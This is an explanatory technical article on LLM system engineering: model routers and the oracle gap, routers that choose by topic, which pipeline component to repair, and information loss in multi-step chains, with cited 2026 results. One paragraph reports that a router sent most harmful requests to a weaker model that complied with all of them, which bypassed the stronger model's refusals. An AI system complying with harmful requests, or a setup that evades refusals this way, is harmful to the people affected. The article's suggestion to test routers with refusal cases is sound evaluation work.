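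No real router could close all of this gap, because the oracle also benefits from lucky answers. If nine models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 92% of the time, but a router couldn't predict which one from the question. Chen (2026) estimates in *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?* that such luck explains 12–36% of the reported gap for several groups of open models.

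*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The five best methods on each benchmark differed by only 0.22 points on average, while the best router setups were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The leaders included k-nearest neighbours, a very simple method that finds past queries with similar embeddings and picks the model that did best on them.

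The routers mostly learned which models are good overall. They chose each model about as often on hard queries, which few of the models could answer, as on queries in general. Routing is supposed to help with hard queries, but the routers were weakest on them. Hard queries made up 8.5% to 43.2% of queries, depending on the benchmark, but accounted for 53–81% of the oracle gap.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether better training would solve the problem. They increased the training set from 23,027 queries to 302,371, used an encoder (the network that turns each query into an embedding) about three times as large, and trained the encoder and router together. Average accuracy over eight routers rose by 1.24 points, which closed 8.5% of the oracle gap and left a gap of 13.27 points. The router that improved most gained 2.13 points, or about 15% of the average starting gap. With the same extra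 data and larger encoder, k-nearest neighbours matched the eight routers' average without training the encoder.

Luck probably explains little of this result, since about 93% of the gap remained when Lu and colleagues took ten answers from each model and counted the majority result. They suggest giving routers evidence from a first attempt, such as part of a model's answer or its confidence. For a database question, a system could run the cheap model's query and call the stronger model if the query produces an error, but this wouldn't catch a query that runs and returns the wrong rows.

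### Judging by subject instead of difficulty

Routing between one cheap model and one clearly stronger model is easier, because the router only has to judge how difficult each request is. But Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin found in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (EACL 2026) that routers often choose based on the request's subject instead. They wrote or collected requests that the weaker model could answer as well as the stronger one, and measured how many each router still sent to the stronger model.

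| Router | Simple programming | One-step arithmetic | Simple translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, matrix factorisation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open, BERT classifier | 100% | 98% | 93.8% |
| Open, language-model classifier | 92% | 100% | 97.9% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 70% | 65.3% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 64% | 79.5% |

The three open routers sent only 20–55% of a set of writing requests to the stronger model, so they weren't using it for everything. Amazon's commercial routers did better on programming but still sent most one-step arithmetic to the stronger model. The models are now old, and the programming and arithmetic sets had only 50 problems each, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

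With such a router, easy queries usually still get good answers, but they cost more. Suppose the stronger model costs ten times as much per query. Sending it only the 500 complex queries in the earlier set of 10,000 would raise the total cost by 45%. Sending it the 4,000 finance queries instead would raise the cost by 360%, and complex queries on other subjects would still go to the cheaper model.

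Routing can also affect safety. Kassem and colleagues found that the matrix factorisation router sent 96% of a set of harmful requests to the weaker model. That model, Mistral 7B, complied with all of them, while GPT-4o refused them when they were plainly worded. A regression set for a router should therefore include requests the system ought to refuse.

### Which component to correct

In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested the obvious repair for a failing chain of components, which is to correct the component that causes the most failures. They used simulated requests to a shop, such as cancelling an order. Their system had the four components described earlier: a query rewriter, a planner, a tool selector and an answer writer. They ran it with each of three language models and scored only its first action, not whether it completed the task.

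A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a reference output for each component. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the real outputs with these and gave each a severity s from 0 (no error) to 0.99. The failure index for one request is

F = −Σ ln(1 − sᵢ), summed over the four components

so lower is better. A severity of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a severity of 0.95 adds 3.00, which means that one very bad step counts for more than four mediocre ones.

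To find the cause of the failures, Yoon and Kim replaced one component's output with the reference, reran the later components, and measured how far the index fell. They did this on 500 requests. Next they tried the same repair at each component in turn. They added five examples to its prompt, each with an input, the wrong output and the correct output, chosen from the most severe errors on the 500 requests. They tested the repairs on 111 other requests. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

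| Component | Fall in the index with the reference output | Change in the index after adding examples |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | 0.357 | −0.191 |
| Planner | 0.817 | −0.043 |
| Tool selector | 1.018 | +0.243 |
| Answer writer | 0.589 | −0.024 |

The tool selector contributed most to the failures, but adding examples there made the system worse. The query rewriter contributed least, and adding examples there gave the best result. The other two models showed the same order between these two components:

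| Model | Index before | Change, examples at tool selector | Change, examples at query rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.687 | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.533 | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.601 | −0.013 | −0.402 |

The difference between the two repairs is the strongest result. It is significant for GPT-4o mini (p = 0.008 after Holm's correction) and Qwen (p < 0.001 before correction), but not for Llama (p = 0.059 before correction and 0.177 after). The harm at the tool selector is also significant for GPT-4o mini (p = 0.036 after correction) and Qwen (p < 0.001 before correction). The gain at the query rewriter is not significant for any of the three models after correction, so the experiment does not show that adding examples there is better than doing nothing.

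The share of requests on which the system's first tool matched the reference, a simpler measure, followed a similar pattern. For GPT-4o mini, it fell from 37.8% to 33.3% with examples at the tool selector and rose to 44.1% with examples at the query rewriter. For Qwen, it fell from 44.9% to 24.5% with examples at the tool selector. It stayed at 44.9% with examples at the query rewriter, so the large improvement in Qwen's index didn't come from choosing the right tool more often.

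### Did later components adapt to earlier errors?

Yoon and Kim suggest that each component adapts to the usual errors of the one before it, an implicit arrangement they call a linguistic contract. If the answer writer has adapted to the tool selector's typical mistakes, changing those mistakes could make its answers worse.

Their evidence is a measure of how often the tool selector acts as a "compensator". The rate was 98.2% for GPT-4o mini and 96.0% for Qwen, the two models that got worse, and 0% for Llama, which didn't. This fits the explanation, but it amounts to only three data points, and the measure has other problems:

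- The main text defines a compensator as a case where later components absorb earlier errors. The appendix defines it as a case where the component's own output improves when its input is cleaner. The second definition doesn't show that anything later depends on the errors.
- The measure comes from the same kind of output replacement as the diagnosis. For GPT-4o mini's tool selector, its average is −1.014, almost the exact opposite of the 1.018 in the table. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that an independent measure is needed.
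- Nobody trained the components together. They are separate calls to a model with fixed weights, so it is unclear how one would have adapted to another's errors.

The examples could also explain the harm. All five examples given to the tool selector showed the model choosing the wrong tool. GPT-4o mini's first tool differed from the reference in only 12 of the 500 requests they came from, but in 62% of the test requests. Five extreme cases from such a different set may have been bad guidance. Qwen's examples also came from GPT-4o mini's errors, so they may have corrected mistakes that Qwen didn't make.

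Other changes to the tool selector did no harm. Rewriting its instructions or giving it a stronger model left the index almost unchanged. Supplying the reference action lowered the index by 2.0 for GPT-4o mini and 1.8 for Llama, though part of that fall is automatic because supplying the action removes the tool selector's own severity from the sum. The results are therefore evidence against giving the tool selector this kind of example, but not against changing it in other ways. Choosing examples at random from the tool selector's ordinary errors would be a useful next test.

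### When the later repair works better

Repairing an earlier component isn't always the right approach either. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied chains in which each step sees only the previous step's output. A step that summarises a mathematics problem as a list of quantities, for example, may leave out how they relate, and later steps can't recover that information.

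On MATH-500, the open model Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of the problems with a four-step chain of this kind. When every step also received the original problem, it solved 55.5%. A single call to the same model solved 79.5%, so replacing the chain with a single call would have improved accuracy more than giving each step the original problem.

Bu and colleagues then built a chain that lost information between its second and third steps, and showed the original problem to either the second step or the third. Showing it to the third step worked better in all seven models they tested. On MATH-500, showing it to the second step was worse than no repair in all seven models, by 0.5 to 7 points.

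In Bu and colleagues' experiments, giving every step the original problem typically increased the number of tokens the models read by only 17%. Changing the instructions can also help. When they instructed the model, at the step that lists quantities, to keep "every relationship stated between them", the loss for Gemma 3 12B in a three-step chain fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. These tests used mathematics problems and models with at most 24 billion parameters, so a developer with a larger model would need to measure the loss rather than assume it is as big.

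Knowing the cause of a failure doesn't determine where or how to repair it. In *RESKILL* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent lists possible causes of a failed task, picks the change to its written instructions that covers the most likely ones, and tries again. The method raised final success by an average of 3.7 points over rewriting the instructions directly. Listing causes without the rest of the method gained only about 0.4 points. But Deng and colleagues retested only the failed tasks, which was also a weakness of the experiment with database hints.

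A developer whose system has four components can try the same small repair on each one and compare the results on complete tasks, including some the system already gets right.

### Choosing among the repairs

The choice depends on why the slice fails, how common it is, and how well the system can recognise it.

| Repair | When to try it | Cost | Share of traffic it suits | Risk to easy queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
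| Correct a prompt, or pass on the original question | A component lacks information or keeps making the same error | A few test runs and some extra tokens | Any | Moderate, because every query that reaches the component is affected |
| Split the query | The facts are in different documents | Extra searches, and training if a prompted model splits badly | Any, if a gate recognises these queries | High if the system splits every query |
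| Route to a stronger model | The stronger model does much better on the slice, and the system can recognise difficulty | A higher price for every query sent | Small | Low for accuracy if the stronger model is at least as good on easy queries, but mistakes cost money |
| Retrain the model | The model lacks a skill even when it has the right information | Data, training and a full regression test | Large | High, because the weights change for every query |

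Correcting the prompt is usually the first thing to try, because it is quick to test and easy to undo. If the model still fails when the prompt contains the right information, the developer can test whether a stronger model succeeds on the same queries. If it does, the developer can route those queries to it. Routing can add an ability that the system never had, which falling back to the old version after a bad patch cannot do.

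Whether routing or retraining is cheaper depends mainly on the number of complex queries. Suppose the stronger model costs two cents more per query, and retraining costs $10,000 including the data and tests. Retraining pays for itself after 500,000 complex queries. A service with 10,000 queries a day would take 1,000 days to reach that number if 5% were complex, and 100 days if half were. At 5%, a better or cheaper model will probably be available long before then, so the developer should route the complex queries and spend the money on testing how well the router recognises them.
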